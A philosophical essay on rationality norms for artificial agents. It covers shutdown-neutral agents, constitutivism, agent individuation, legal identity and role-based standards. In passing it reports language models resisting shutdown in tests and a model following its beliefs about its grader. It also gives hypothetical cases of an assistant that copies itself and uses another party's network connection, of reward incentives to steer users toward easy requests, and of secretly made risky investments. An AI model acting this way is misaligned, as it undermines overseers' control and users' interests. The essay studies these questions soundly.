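If finishing safely is worth 1, damaging the records −10 and shutting down 0, the expected value of carrying on falls from 0.89 before the request to about −0.69 after it, so the agent should now want to shut down. This doesn't violate any of Thornley's assumptions, but the request has this effect only if the agent cares about the records and thinks the company knows something the agent doesn't.

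An agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. It would then prefer a history in which it does what the company asks to one in which it doesn't, even if everything afterwards is the same. This violates the last assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that training could be quite imperfect without producing an agent so unconcerned about people that it ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe. He is mainly asking whether we could shut down an agent about to cause such a catastrophe, and his reply is more persuasive there than for ordinary shutdowns, where carrying on would do little harm.

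### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between outcomes where the shutdown button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents of this kind, which would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown.

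Suppose the billing agent might run for one day or five. It prefers a one-day history with 11 correct bills to a one-day history with 10, but has no preference between a five-day history with 40 correct bills and either of the one-day histories. These are gaps in its preferences, not ties, so it violates completeness. As we saw earlier, this needn't expose it to a money pump.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* explains that POST, together with other conditions, implies that an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between histories of different lengths. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent roughly maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each length as fixed. The agent acts as a person might if she were certain that nothing she did could affect when she would die.

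An agent that doesn't care whether it keeps running could still plan ahead. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it will run tomorrow. If it spends an hour preparing today, it will correct one fewer bill today but four more tomorrow if it is still running. The expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2 bills, which is more than the one it loses, so it should prepare. But it wouldn't give up correcting even one bill to raise its chance of running tomorrow. A bird with the same attitude would see no point in looking for food just to stay alive.

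Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained simple agents to behave in roughly this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and some could make the game longer by moving onto a button. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths $l$, and usefulness by

$$\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{E(C\mid l)}{E^*(C\mid l)}$$

where $E(C\mid l)$ is the average number of coins the agent collects in a game of length $l$ and $E^*(C\mid l)$ is the most that any agent could expect to collect in that time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

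Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out what an agent loses when it doesn't extend the game. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long game. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, but it also has a usefulness of 1, because it collects everything it can in whatever time it has. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and still scores 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

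Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent makes the best of every possible length but ignores its own influence on the length. Thorstad regards the lost coins as a "safety tax" and thinks we should establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown before we accept it.

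An agent that won't give anything up to extend its run loses whatever the extra time would have brought. How much this matters depends on the job. This unwillingness would be a serious defect in a robot on a remote planet that had to decide for itself when to recharge. But the billing agent's company can decide how long to run it, and can restart it if there is more work to do. Agents like this may lose very little by leaving the decision to people.

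The proposal separates having a goal from having a reason to keep running, whether or not that is worth its drawbacks. A neutral agent aims to produce correct bills and chooses effective means within whatever time it has, but it has no reason to extend that time. Someone who thinks rationality requires complete preferences will call this a defect. On a less demanding view, an agent can be instrumentally rational without a stake in its own survival.

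### What shutdown tests can tell us

Some recent language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, though clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance, according to reviews by Thorstad and by Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. These tests don't show whether a model values its own existence, because the models usually had an unfinished task, which can give an agent a reason to keep running whether or not it values its existence. Chin concludes that nobody has demonstrated a survival drive like an animal's, and that the behaviour results from the goal, the environment and the available actions together.

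A model could behave the same way in such a test whether it wanted to finish its task, get its grader's approval or continue existing. To tell these goals apart, researchers would need cases where the goals favour different actions, such as when a model has finished its task and has nothing more to gain by staying on, or when it knows a better replacement is ready to take over. If a model still resisted shutdown in these cases, that would be some evidence that it valued its own continuation, although it might also be imitating what people write about facing death. If it didn't resist, it might still value its existence but care more about following instructions.

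## Are the rules of rationality part of being a single agent?

An agent that doesn't care whether it keeps running still has to choose suitable means to its goals while it runs. Some philosophers, known as constitutivists, think norms like this one bind agents because following them is part of being an agent. Such norms would apply to the billing agent as much as to the bird, because the argument for them doesn't depend on needs.

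Constitutivists say that someone who systematically ignored the norms of rationality would not be an agent, just as someone who moves chess pieces wherever she likes isn't playing chess at all. But people can decline to play chess, so its rules bind only those who have a reason to play. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists therefore have to show both that the norms follow from the nature of agency and that agency isn't optional in the way chess is.

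### How principles unify an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard derives the rules of rationality from what it takes for a divided self to act as one. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she discusses people whose brains have lost the main connection between their two halves. In some experiments, each half seems unaware of what the other is doing. If the halves disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs, the two sides of the body would work against each other and neither half would succeed. Because the halves share one body, they have to settle on one course of action. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of conflicting desires in an ordinary person.

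A person deciding between two desires thinks of herself as choosing between them, not just waiting to see which is stronger, and that means looking for reasons to act on one rather than the other. Korsgaard argues that she must therefore identify with some principle or way of choosing. Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, takes years, so they also have to treat their future selves as part of the same agent.

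Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, compares a unified person to a state. People who share a history and a territory may form a nation, but they form a state only when they adopt procedures for making decisions that count as everyone's. She contrasts this with Hume's picture, in which reason and passion compete for control. On her view, a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not from some force within her.

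Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) bases an argument about norms on this idea. In Garnett's reconstruction (*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, 2011), to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. To be the *cause* of the end, you have to take suitable means to it, which is the norm of instrumental rationality. For *you* to be the cause, you have to act on a principle that you would also apply in relevantly similar cases. Korsgaard thinks someone who treated every impulse as a special case would be "a mere heap" of impulses.

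Suppose the billing agent starts a patch when it reads a complaint about speed, drops the patch for a rewrite when it reads one about safety, and drops the rewrite when it reads another about speed. It never repairs the program. On Korsgaard's view, it also never chooses anything, because each message determines what it does next.

This seems to make irrational action impossible, since anything that broke the norms would not be an action. Korsgaard replies that a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house, and stops being one only when it gives almost no shelter. Similarly, an irrational action is defective but still an action. Garnett objects that this reply needs a scale from better to worse, while Korsgaard's argument about impulses seems to be all or nothing, because an agent either acts on a general principle or doesn't.

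Garnett also doubts that agents need general principles. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot bear to sign the papers. She endorses her desire to keep this child, without any view about what other mothers should do or what she would do with another child. It is hard to believe that she isn't an agent. If Garnett is right, an agent has to settle its conflicts, but not the same way every time. Korsgaard's argument would then better support a requirement to take the means to one's ends than a requirement to be consistent from one case to the next.

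### Animals and beings with needs

Korsgaard's argument for principles doesn't depend on hunger or death, but self-maintenance is central to her account of animals. *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2004) follows Aristotle in describing a living thing as matter arranged so that it maintains and reproduces that arrangement. An animal does this partly by perceiving its surroundings and acting on what it perceives. Its instincts serve as its principles. A cat sees a small scurrying creature as something to chase, and a puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as something to avoid. A human being can also notice that she is inclined to chase or avoid something, and ask whether she should.

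Korsgaard extends agency beyond humans. Kohler explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals* that an animal governs its movements by its own instincts and can succeed or fail at what it is doing. It can choose between hiding places but has no control over what makes one worth choosing. Kohler thinks this kind of agency, which comes in degrees, extends further than Korsgaard allows and may include some creatures that respond to their surroundings without perceiving them.

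The billing agent doesn't fit easily into this scheme. It can state its grounds for preferring a patch and consider whether they are good, which resembles the capacity Korsgaard considers distinctive of rational beings. But it has no animal nature for this capacity to work on. Korsgaard says that bad petrol is bad for a car only in a loose sense, because the car exists to serve people and not itself. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she goes further, arguing that the good came into existence with life and that everything good is good for someone. Even a hammer's virtues depend on its user, since it must be heavy enough to drive a nail but light enough for a human arm.

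Her theory could therefore require the billing agent to take effective means to its ends while implying that its success is good only for the company and its customers. The theory gives a reason to be instrumentally rational that doesn't depend on having needs, but no such reason to have some ends rather than others.

Kant, whose ethics Korsgaard develops, gave needs a different role. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he contrasts human beings with a perfectly good will, such as God's. A perfectly good will always acts as reason requires, so the laws of reason describe what it does but don't command it. "Ought" applies only to beings that might act otherwise. Humans might act against reason because they are finite and their needs give them inclinations that can conflict with it.

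A machine without needs may still lack a perfectly good will. The billing agent can't be tempted by hunger, but it can still forget half of its plan or pass a faulty test to please its grader. "Ought" applies to any agent that can go wrong, whether or not needs are the cause.

But some of Kant's rules depend on needs. He distinguished rules of skill, which tell people how to achieve whatever ends they have, from counsels of prudence, which tell them how to be happy. He assumed that all dependent rational beings want happiness, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he traced this desire to their needs. The billing agent can use rules of skill to repair the program, but it has no use for counsels of prudence unless it has its own happiness to pursue.

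### Why be an agent?

David Enoch challenged the constitutivist strategy in a 2006 paper, *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose a chess player's best move is to advance her rook, but the building is about to collapse. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is best, but they don't give her a reason to stay and make it. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise have authority over someone only if she has a reason to be an agent.

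Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists consider essential to agency. When the shmagent is told that it isn't really acting, it answers that it is happy not to act and asks why it should be an agent. The norms of agency can't supply a reason, because the shmagent is questioning their authority. Enoch concludes that constitutivism can't fully explain why norms bind us.

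Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agents exercise agency in everything else they do, including playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to play. They also exercise it when they question it, since asking for a reason to be an agent already involves weighing reasons. Even a person considering suicide is exercising agency, and if she decides to go ahead, she has to remain an agent long enough to carry out her plan.

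Enoch suggests that a shmagent might accept that it can't leave the game of agency but play half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers that this makes sense for chess, where someone forced to play at gunpoint might only go through the motions. But going through the motions to satisfy a gunman is itself acting for a reason, so a person can't merely pretend to be an agent in this way.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also rejects Enoch's objection but denies that agency is inescapable. People escape it every night by falling asleep. They can also escape it on purpose, though they have to perform one last action to do so. Silverstein argues that this doesn't make agency inescapable, just as he can leave his office even though he first has to do something in it, such as standing up.

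Sometimes an agent should stop being an agent, for example by accepting a general anaesthetic. Silverstein thinks this does not threaten the norms of agency, because those norms make accepting the anaesthetic the right choice. They apply to the patient because she is an agent now, whether or not she has a reason to remain one.

His own reply to Enoch is that only agents have reasons for action. To have a reason to do something, one must be able to act for reasons. A sleeping person, for example, can't wake up for a reason, and so has no reason to wake up. The norms of agency settle whether an agent should go on being an agent, but asking whether a non-agent has a reason to become one wrongly assumes that non-agents can have reasons to do things.

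This reply is better than the appeal to inescapability because it doesn't have to explain away sleep and death. But it depends on a demanding view of what acting for a reason involves. Silverstein thinks squirrels don't have reasons, but acknowledges that other philosophers consider a suitable desire and belief enough for acting for a reason. On their view, a squirrel or the billing agent could have reasons without the features Korsgaard considers essential to agency. We would then need another argument to show that either of them is subject to her norms.

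### Almost an agent

In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) applies Enoch's objection to structural rationality. Leffler's examples are the norms of intending the means one believes necessary for one's ends and of believing what one takes to follow from one's other beliefs. A constitutivist might say that these norms are part of what makes a state an intention or a belief.

Ferrero's reply shows at most that an agent can't argue its way out of agency. Leffler points out that something could be very similar to an agent without ever having been one by constitutivist standards, so it would have no agency to escape.

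Suppose the billing agent has states that work much like intentions, except that they have no built-in connection to necessary means. It plans to correct the bills by Friday and has worked out that it needs a password, but it forms no plan to get one. If the means-end norm is part of what makes a state an intention, the agent has no intentions and so doesn't break the norm. The constitutivist can call the agent a bad tool for the company but can't call it irrational. This is hard to accept, because failing to get the password looks like the kind of mistake the norm is meant to rule out.

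A constitutivist could answer that the failure looks irrational only because we are treating the system as an agent. But then the norm's authority depends on which systems we classify as agents. The billing agent meets a minimal definition, but that doesn't settle the classification, because a chess engine meets it too. Ferrero has in mind agents that can respond to reasons and also ask for and give them.

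Interpretationism supports a weaker connection between agency and coherence, since it requires only that an agent be coherent enough for others to predict its behaviour from its goals. An agent that usually takes the means to its ends but sometimes forgets is still easy to interpret, so the theory doesn't explain what is wrong with an occasional lapse.

### Agents that other people start and stop

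If the company halts the billing agent, the agent is in much the same position as a sleeping person. On Silverstein's view, it has no reasons while it is off, and the norms of agency apply to it again when the company restarts it and it considers what to do. Ferrero also allows that people can lose their agency involuntarily. So the agent is still subject to these norms while it is running, even though the company can halt it.

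The company can also choose whether to use the same neural network as an agent or only to predict text, a choice that nobody has about a sleeping person. Garnett explains Korsgaard's comparison with houses as follows. The standards for a good house bind anyone trying to build one, and everyone who acts is trying to make an agent of herself. With the billing agent, a developer does much of the building and may decide that a text predictor would be more useful. The standards for agents are therefore optional for the developer, as the rules of chess are, though they could still be inescapable for the resulting system.

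A language model trained only to predict text raises a problem for Ferrero's claim that beings truly indifferent to agency could resemble agents for long only under extraordinary circumstances. He compares such a being, if it happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, to a parrot taught to recite the speech, and such a parrot isn't challenging anyone. But the model can continue the speech at length and answer objections to it, and this resemblance to agents is no accident, because the model learned from what agents wrote.

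Ferrero can still say that producing the words of a challenge isn't the same as making one, but he can't treat a long and apparently sensible argument as strong evidence that a system is taking part in agency. We also need to know how the words affect what the system does. If the billing agent writes "I need the password first" and then gets the password, the sentence helps control its behaviour. If the same network writes that sentence while continuing a story about a programmer, it doesn't then look for a password. Whatever is inescapable about agency would therefore belong to some uses of the network, not to the network itself.

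### Where one artificial agent ends

If the network isn't the agent, we have to say what is. For an organism, self-maintenance largely determines what the agent is, as Barandiaran and Almendros's condition of individuality implies. Korsgaard relies on the human body instead, but she thinks it is the basic unit of action only given present technology. She considers Thomas Nagel's example of a society that copies each person into new matter every year after the age of thirty. Someone copied this way could carry out long plans and keep up relationships, so Korsgaard would count the whole series of bodies as one person.

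We could identify the billing agent with any of several things:

- the trained model, which may work for thousands of companies at once
- a running instance of the model, which ends when someone shuts it down
- a conversation, with its own instructions and record of what has happened
- a group of copies working on the same job

Physical location doesn't settle what counts as a single agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even a single conversation can move between computer chips in different parts of the world.

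Suppose two copies of the billing agent maintain the same company's program and share a budget of computing time. The first cares most about speed and prefers a patch to a rewrite, while the second cares most about safety and prefers the rewrite. Each would give up a minute of that time to get the option it prefers, and each copy's preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory.

The company currently plans to do the rewrite. A trader takes a minute from the first copy in exchange for changing the plan to the patch, then takes a minute from the second in exchange for changing it back. After ten rounds, the company has the plan it started with and 20 fewer minutes. Both copies would rather have the rewrite with those minutes than without them. The trader has run a money pump on the pair, although neither copy has the cyclic preferences that would make a single agent vulnerable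 to one.

The pair is either one agent with inconsistent preferences or two consistent agents that coordinate badly. Suppose instead that the copies worked for different companies, each with its own plan and budget. The trader could then move one company from a rewrite to a patch and the other from a patch to a rewrite. Each copy would get what it preferred in exchange for a minute of its own company's time, so nothing would need correcting, even though the copies' preferences would be just as opposed.

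The original pump works only because the copies don't take each other into account. If the first copy knew that the second would reverse any change, it would keep its minute. People with divided brains usually act normally in everyday life because the two halves find other ways to communicate. Korsgaard notes that when one half turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the tug and looks too. The copies could similarly share a record of their decisions.

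But to choose between their plans, the copies need more than communication. They need a way to resolve the disagreement, such as a rule that safety comes before speed. The program can follow only one plan at a time, just as a person has only one body, so Korsgaard's argument for unity applies to the copies even though neither has to stay alive. The argument is much weaker when the copies work on separate programs and share nothing.

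Researchers in AI and economics usually assume that each agent has a well-defined identity, preferences and beliefs. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer observes that designers of AI systems have to specify these things, including where one agent ends and another begins. The billing agent's developer could give all the copies one objective and require them to act consistently as a group, or give each company's copy its own objective. Separate objectives make more sense if one copy is negotiating for a buyer and another for a seller. The axioms apply to whatever the developer treats as a single agent, but they don't determine what that should be.

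The same choice affects how we interpret experiments on language models. Researchers who compare a model's answers across many conversations are usually testing the model as a whole. If each conversation is a separate agent, two conversations that rank the same options differently are no more irrational than two people who disagree. Contradictions within a single conversation would still be irrational. A company that relies on both answers would also still have a problem, because it has to act on one plan.

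### Counting agents for the law

Arbel and colleagues discuss the boundary problem as a question of legal responsibility. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later, investigators arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility. It isn't clear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or 18.

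The law needs to connect each action to a person who can answer for it, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They think identifiers for AI systems, such as those Alan Chan and colleagues propose, could help. But they expect people to supervise AI agents less closely in future, so they also want the law to influence the agents directly. A fine deters an agent only if it makes the agent's goals harder to achieve. The law would therefore have to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, which Arbel and colleagues call thick identity.

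One proposal is a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to act for the company. Similarly, in Korsgaard's comparison, a state's constitution determines whose decisions count as the state's.

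Arbel and colleagues would let competition determine which AIs belong together, rather than deciding in advance. They argue that AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the AIs running an A-corp would have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. An A-corp that gave control to the wrong AIs would waste its resources and eventually go out of business. Over time, the A-corps that survive should be the ones that act as coherent agents.

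This argument works best for AIs with goals that take a long time and a lot of resources to achieve. A copy that exists for ten minutes to test a router may have little reason to protect a budget it will never use. Competition may also leave much incoherence in place, as it does in human companies whose boards decide by majority vote. But the proposal would still give a clear answer about the two billing agents. If they belonged to the same A-corp, it would have reason to settle their dispute because the dispute would waste its computing time. If they belonged to different A-corps, the law would treat them as separate parties, free to want different things.

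## Could the standards come from the work an artificial agent is made to do?

Constitutivists try to derive the norms of rationality from what it is to be an agent. People who build artificial agents more often start with what they want a machine to do, and many have wanted it to think like a person. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), by Besold and Uckelman, argues that AI's standard of rationality comes from this aim.

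### As people reason, or as they should

Psychologists compare how people reason with how they ought to, and often find that people break the rules of logic and probability. Besold and Uckelman argue that AI researchers turn the description of how people actually reason into a standard that machines ought to meet. One reason is that people find unfamiliar behaviour frightening and have to understand a machine to work with it. Another is that Alan Turing's test requires a machine to pass for a human in written conversation, which a perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail to do.

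This explains part of AI's history, but it is a poor guide to what we should want from the billing agent. A company whose clerks tend to overlook expired discounts doesn't want its agent to overlook them too. An agent can also be easy to understand without sharing our mistakes, for example by setting out its calculation step by step. Besold and Uckelman make an exception for the pocket calculator, because nobody cares how it gets its answers so long as they are right. This suggests that human reasoning is the right benchmark only for machines whose job calls for it.

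They also deny that being rational means maximising utility. If it did, they argue, nobody could act rationally but unethically, because utility maximisation becomes an ethical standard once we use it to judge whether someone acted well. They propose calling agents that merely maximise utility "ethical" and keeping "rational" for something broader.

This argument works only if utility measures moral value, as it does for utilitarians. In expected utility theory, utility measures how much the agent prefers an outcome, so a burglar who picks the most profitable house may be maximising expected utility while acting very badly. We can also judge that a burglar picked the wrong house without making any moral judgement.

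Besold and Uckelman's better argument uses a distinction from the economist Tyler Cowen. We can ask whether people choose good means, whether they form their values in a sensible way, and whether those values are the right ones. An agent could maximise utility perfectly and still have the wrong values, formed in a way that makes no sense. So maximising utility can't be all there is to rationality, though it could be part of it.

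### A good clock and a good assistant

A good clock keeps time, because that is what a clock is for. The design theory of goals also appealed to purposes, but it used them to work out what goal an artefact has. Here the purpose sets a standard that applies whether or not the artefact has a goal. The billing agent is a bad billing agent if it sends out wrong bills, even if its only goal is to please its grader.

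Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose replacing the usual aim of satisfying people's preferences with standards based on an AI system's social role. They also reject expected utility theory as the general norm for AI, partly because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation, as we saw with money pumps. They add that consistency can take too much computing, citing a 2022 result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no practical method of choosing satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory exactly.

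They also complain that the theory doesn't specify which preferences an agent should have. We can't use it to work out how to value human and animal lives, for example, or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

They also think that it can be dangerous for an agent to be consistent across everything it does. Suppose an assistant works for someone for months and gets a reward $R(s,c)$ that depends on the situation $s$ and on the context $c$, such as the user's latest request. If the assistant cares about its total reward, it maximises

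$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

where $t$ counts the steps. If easy requests earn 10 points each and hard ones earn 4, five easy requests are worth 50 and five hard ones only 20. The assistant therefore has an incentive to talk the user into asking for easy things.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving an AI assistant complete preferences within any fixed sequence of contexts, and no preference between different sequences. It would then try to do each job well without trying to influence which jobs it gets. The idea extends Thornley's proposal for agents that are neutral about shutdown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such agents on a large scale.

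Expected utility is still useful on this view. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh quality against price or time against comfort, so a single score may be good enough. The role determines what the score includes and when it stops applying.

Developers already use role standards more than their language suggests. When they train a model on human feedback, they typically ask people which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, not which they would enjoy. Someone with no interest in tax can judge which of two answers explains a tax form more clearly. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, these judgements are evidence about what makes a good answer, even though developers call them preferences.

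For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest using a good human assistant as the ideal. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. If the person faces a hard choice between careers, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It doesn't manipulate them, and it leaves room for their values to change. It also considers other people, and may refuse to help with a plan to harm someone.

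### Reasons for having an end

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a different remedy for badly chosen objectives. In what he calls the standard model, designers give a machine an objective and the machine optimises it. But designers rarely ask for exactly what they want. Russell proposes building machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it. Such a machine has an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

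In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) think he should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that aren't worth having. They argue that machines should respond to normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against adopting an end. In their view, a machine that efficiently pursued pointless ends would not really be intelligent, even if people wanted those ends.

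Suppose the company tells the billing agent to send a customer daily reminders about a debt of two cents. An agent built on the standard model sends them. Russell's agent checks that the company wants this and then sends them. An agent of the kind Wright and Sparks describe would also consider that the reminders will annoy the customer and cost more than they recover. It could point this out and still leave the decision to the company, since recognising a reason doesn't require overruling the user.

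Wright and Sparks need to explain why the customer's annoyance is a reason for a machine that may not care about the customer, even though they don't claim that machines could have the freedom Kant thought moral agents need.

### Companies and committees

Companies also pursue goals without having bodies. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some of them are agents because we can't explain their behaviour well without attributing beliefs and goals to them. A profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human. The pedestrians on a street aren't an agent, because calling them one wouldn't help explain what they do. List says an agent needs states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks some companies and some AI systems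 meet these conditions.

In their book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set three kinds of standards for a rational agent, none of which refers to survival. The agent's beliefs should fit the facts, its attitudes should fit each other, and it should act as its attitudes require.

Majority voting can give a committee inconsistent beliefs as well as cyclic preferences. Suppose a company's rule is that a customer owes a surcharge if the discount had ended and the company had told them so. Three managers vote on a disputed bill.

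| | Had the discount ended? | Did the company tell the customer? | Does the customer owe the surcharge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. The committee could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and applying the rule to the results. It would then charge the customer even though two of the three managers think it shouldn't.

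The committee has to be consistent because its job is to decide what customers owe, and a customer can't act on findings that contradict each other. This requirement doesn't depend on the committee's own survival. A defender of the organism-centred view could reply that committees consist of living people who can understand and act on the committee's standards. This is an important difference from the billing agent. The comparison shows that we can sensibly hold something without a body to standards of rationality, but it doesn't show that such standards would apply if no living beings were involved.

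### Investing for a cautious client

An investment assistant's role can settle some of the standards for its choices and leave others open. Suppose a client has $100,000 in savings and hates losing money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces figures from the broker Charles Schwab for three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
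|---|---|---|---|
| Share held in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Final value of $10,000 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

If the assistant maximised expected money, it would choose the aggressive portfolio based on these figures. But a repeat of the largest loss would cost the client $44,400 in that portfolio, compared with $14,000 in the conservative one. The assistant has inherited none of the caution that natural selection may have given the client, so its attitude to risk has to come from somewhere else.

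Clatterbuck and colleagues take three possible answers from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. The assistant might be free to act on any reasonable attitude to risk, including its developer's. It might have to follow an attitude set by an outside standard, whatever the client's own attitude is. Or it might have to defer to the client. Deference suits a "proxy agent", which represents its client as a lawyer does. The other answers suit an "off-the-shelf tool", for which experts decide on a few levels of risk and the client picks one.

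The choice between them depends partly on why the client's caution matters. Suppose the assistant secretly puts all her savings into an extremely risky fund, which happens to do slightly better than a safe one. If she is cautious only as a means of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she minds the risk itself, the assistant has done something she objects to, even though it made her richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the second view favours deference.

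Deferring to a client can be difficult because she may fear both a bad month and being poor when she is old. The first fear is a reason to hold government bonds, but over thirty years bonds alone may leave her with too little, so the second may be a reason to hold some stocks. If she needs the money for next year's rent, the assistant should give more weight to the first fear. Otherwise it should explain the conflict and ask which matters more to her, as a good human adviser would.

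The philosopher Lara Buchak recommends that if the assistant doesn't know how a client feels about risk, it should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. She compares the assistant to a car pool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but she can fix the belts and arrive late without asking.

Clatterbuck and colleagues answer that excessive caution can harm people too. The conservative portfolio ended up worth less than half as much as the aggressive one. Anyone who counts that missed gain as less important than an equal loss is already being cautious, so that weighting can't be a neutral argument for caution. The reply is good, but it matters less for this client because the assistant knows she is cautious.

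Developers may see a choice differently from someone who faces it once, because they are responsible for many copies of an agent. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer is setting a policy for a thousand independent cases, always choosing the safe option saves 1,000 people, while always gambling saves 1,500 on average and almost certainly more than 1,300. Thoma argues that, from the designer's point of view, agents should therefore be neutral about risk in each case.

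The strength of this argument depends on the odds and the number of cases. If the chance of saving three falls to 34 per cent, the gamble still saves more people on average, but over a thousand cases it has only about a two-thirds chance of saving more than 1,000.

The argument is also weaker for investments, because a falling stock market would hurt many clients at once and one client's profits wouldn't pay another's rent. An assistant working for this client should therefore choose something close to the conservative portfolio, unless she decides otherwise after seeing the figures. Its caution would come from her feelings about risk and her need for food and housing, though it has no such need itself.

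### Being judged and having a reason

A slow clock is a bad clock, but it has no reason to speed up. An objector can say that the same may be true of the assistant. Its role gives the firm a standard for deciding when to replace it and the developer a standard for deciding what to fix, but may not give the assistant itself a reason to do anything. If so, we return to the view that calling the agent irrational is just a convenient way of saying that it doesn't do what people want.

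Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a related distinction about responsibility for an agent's actions. Someone is answerable for an action if they can give their reasons for it, and accountable only if they also understand why it was right or wrong. A child who helps an adult rob a bank might know that the aim was to get money but not understand why stealing is wrong. They thought that the language models of 2024 were answerable at most, and that accountability would have to rest with developers and users. List similarly distinguishes agents from moral agents. He would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers build them to be moral agents or someone else takes on the liability.

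One could accept the objection but deny that it matters. A firm that wants to protect its clients needs to know what a good assistant does, and it can learn this without deciding whether the assistant has reasons. That knowledge is enough for many practical purposes, but anyone who replies this way gives up the idea that the assistant could be irrational by any standard of its own.

Another reply is that the assistant, unlike the clock, can use the standard to decide what to do. If it reads that advisers must explain the largest likely loss and changes its advice as a result, the standard partly guides it. But an agent can be guided by a rule without having a good reason to follow it, like a soldier who obeys a criminal order. An agent's role also may not be what guides it, since the late o3 checkpoint followed its beliefs about the grader instead.

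The most promising reply starts from how roles give people reasons. An accountant has reason to check a client's figures because she agreed to do it, she needs her salary, and mistakes would hurt the client. The title "accountant" alone would give her no reason. The assistant doesn't need a salary and probably never agreed to anything, but its mistakes would hurt its client just as much. If every agent that can recognise and prevent harm to others has reason to prevent it, then so does the assistant, and its role determines whose savings it should look after.

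A follower of Hume will reject the last step and say that an assistant who wants only its grader's approval may be a bad assistant without being irrational. So an agent's role isn't enough to establish what rationality requires of it. The argument also needs the claim that other people's interests can give an agent reasons regardless of what it wants.

### When the role is bad

Suppose criminals build an agent to send fake invoices to elderly people. By the standards of this job, a good agent writes convincing invoices and picks people who are easily confused. If an agent's standards come only from its role, this one ought to do both.

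Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the people who assign a role shouldn't have sole control over its standards. They want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the standards, and where real negotiation is impossible, they suggest asking what people would have agreed to. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, but a fair procedure might still give copyright holders a veto. Given a similar veto, the victims of the fake invoices would certainly reject standards that allowed the fraud.

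This reply gives the right answer about fraud, but the standard then gets its authority from fair agreement instead of the role. Real agreements can also leave out the people with the least power, and people may dispute what everyone would have agreed to. Wright and Sparks can reject the job more directly, because the harm to the victims is a reason not to adopt the job's purpose.

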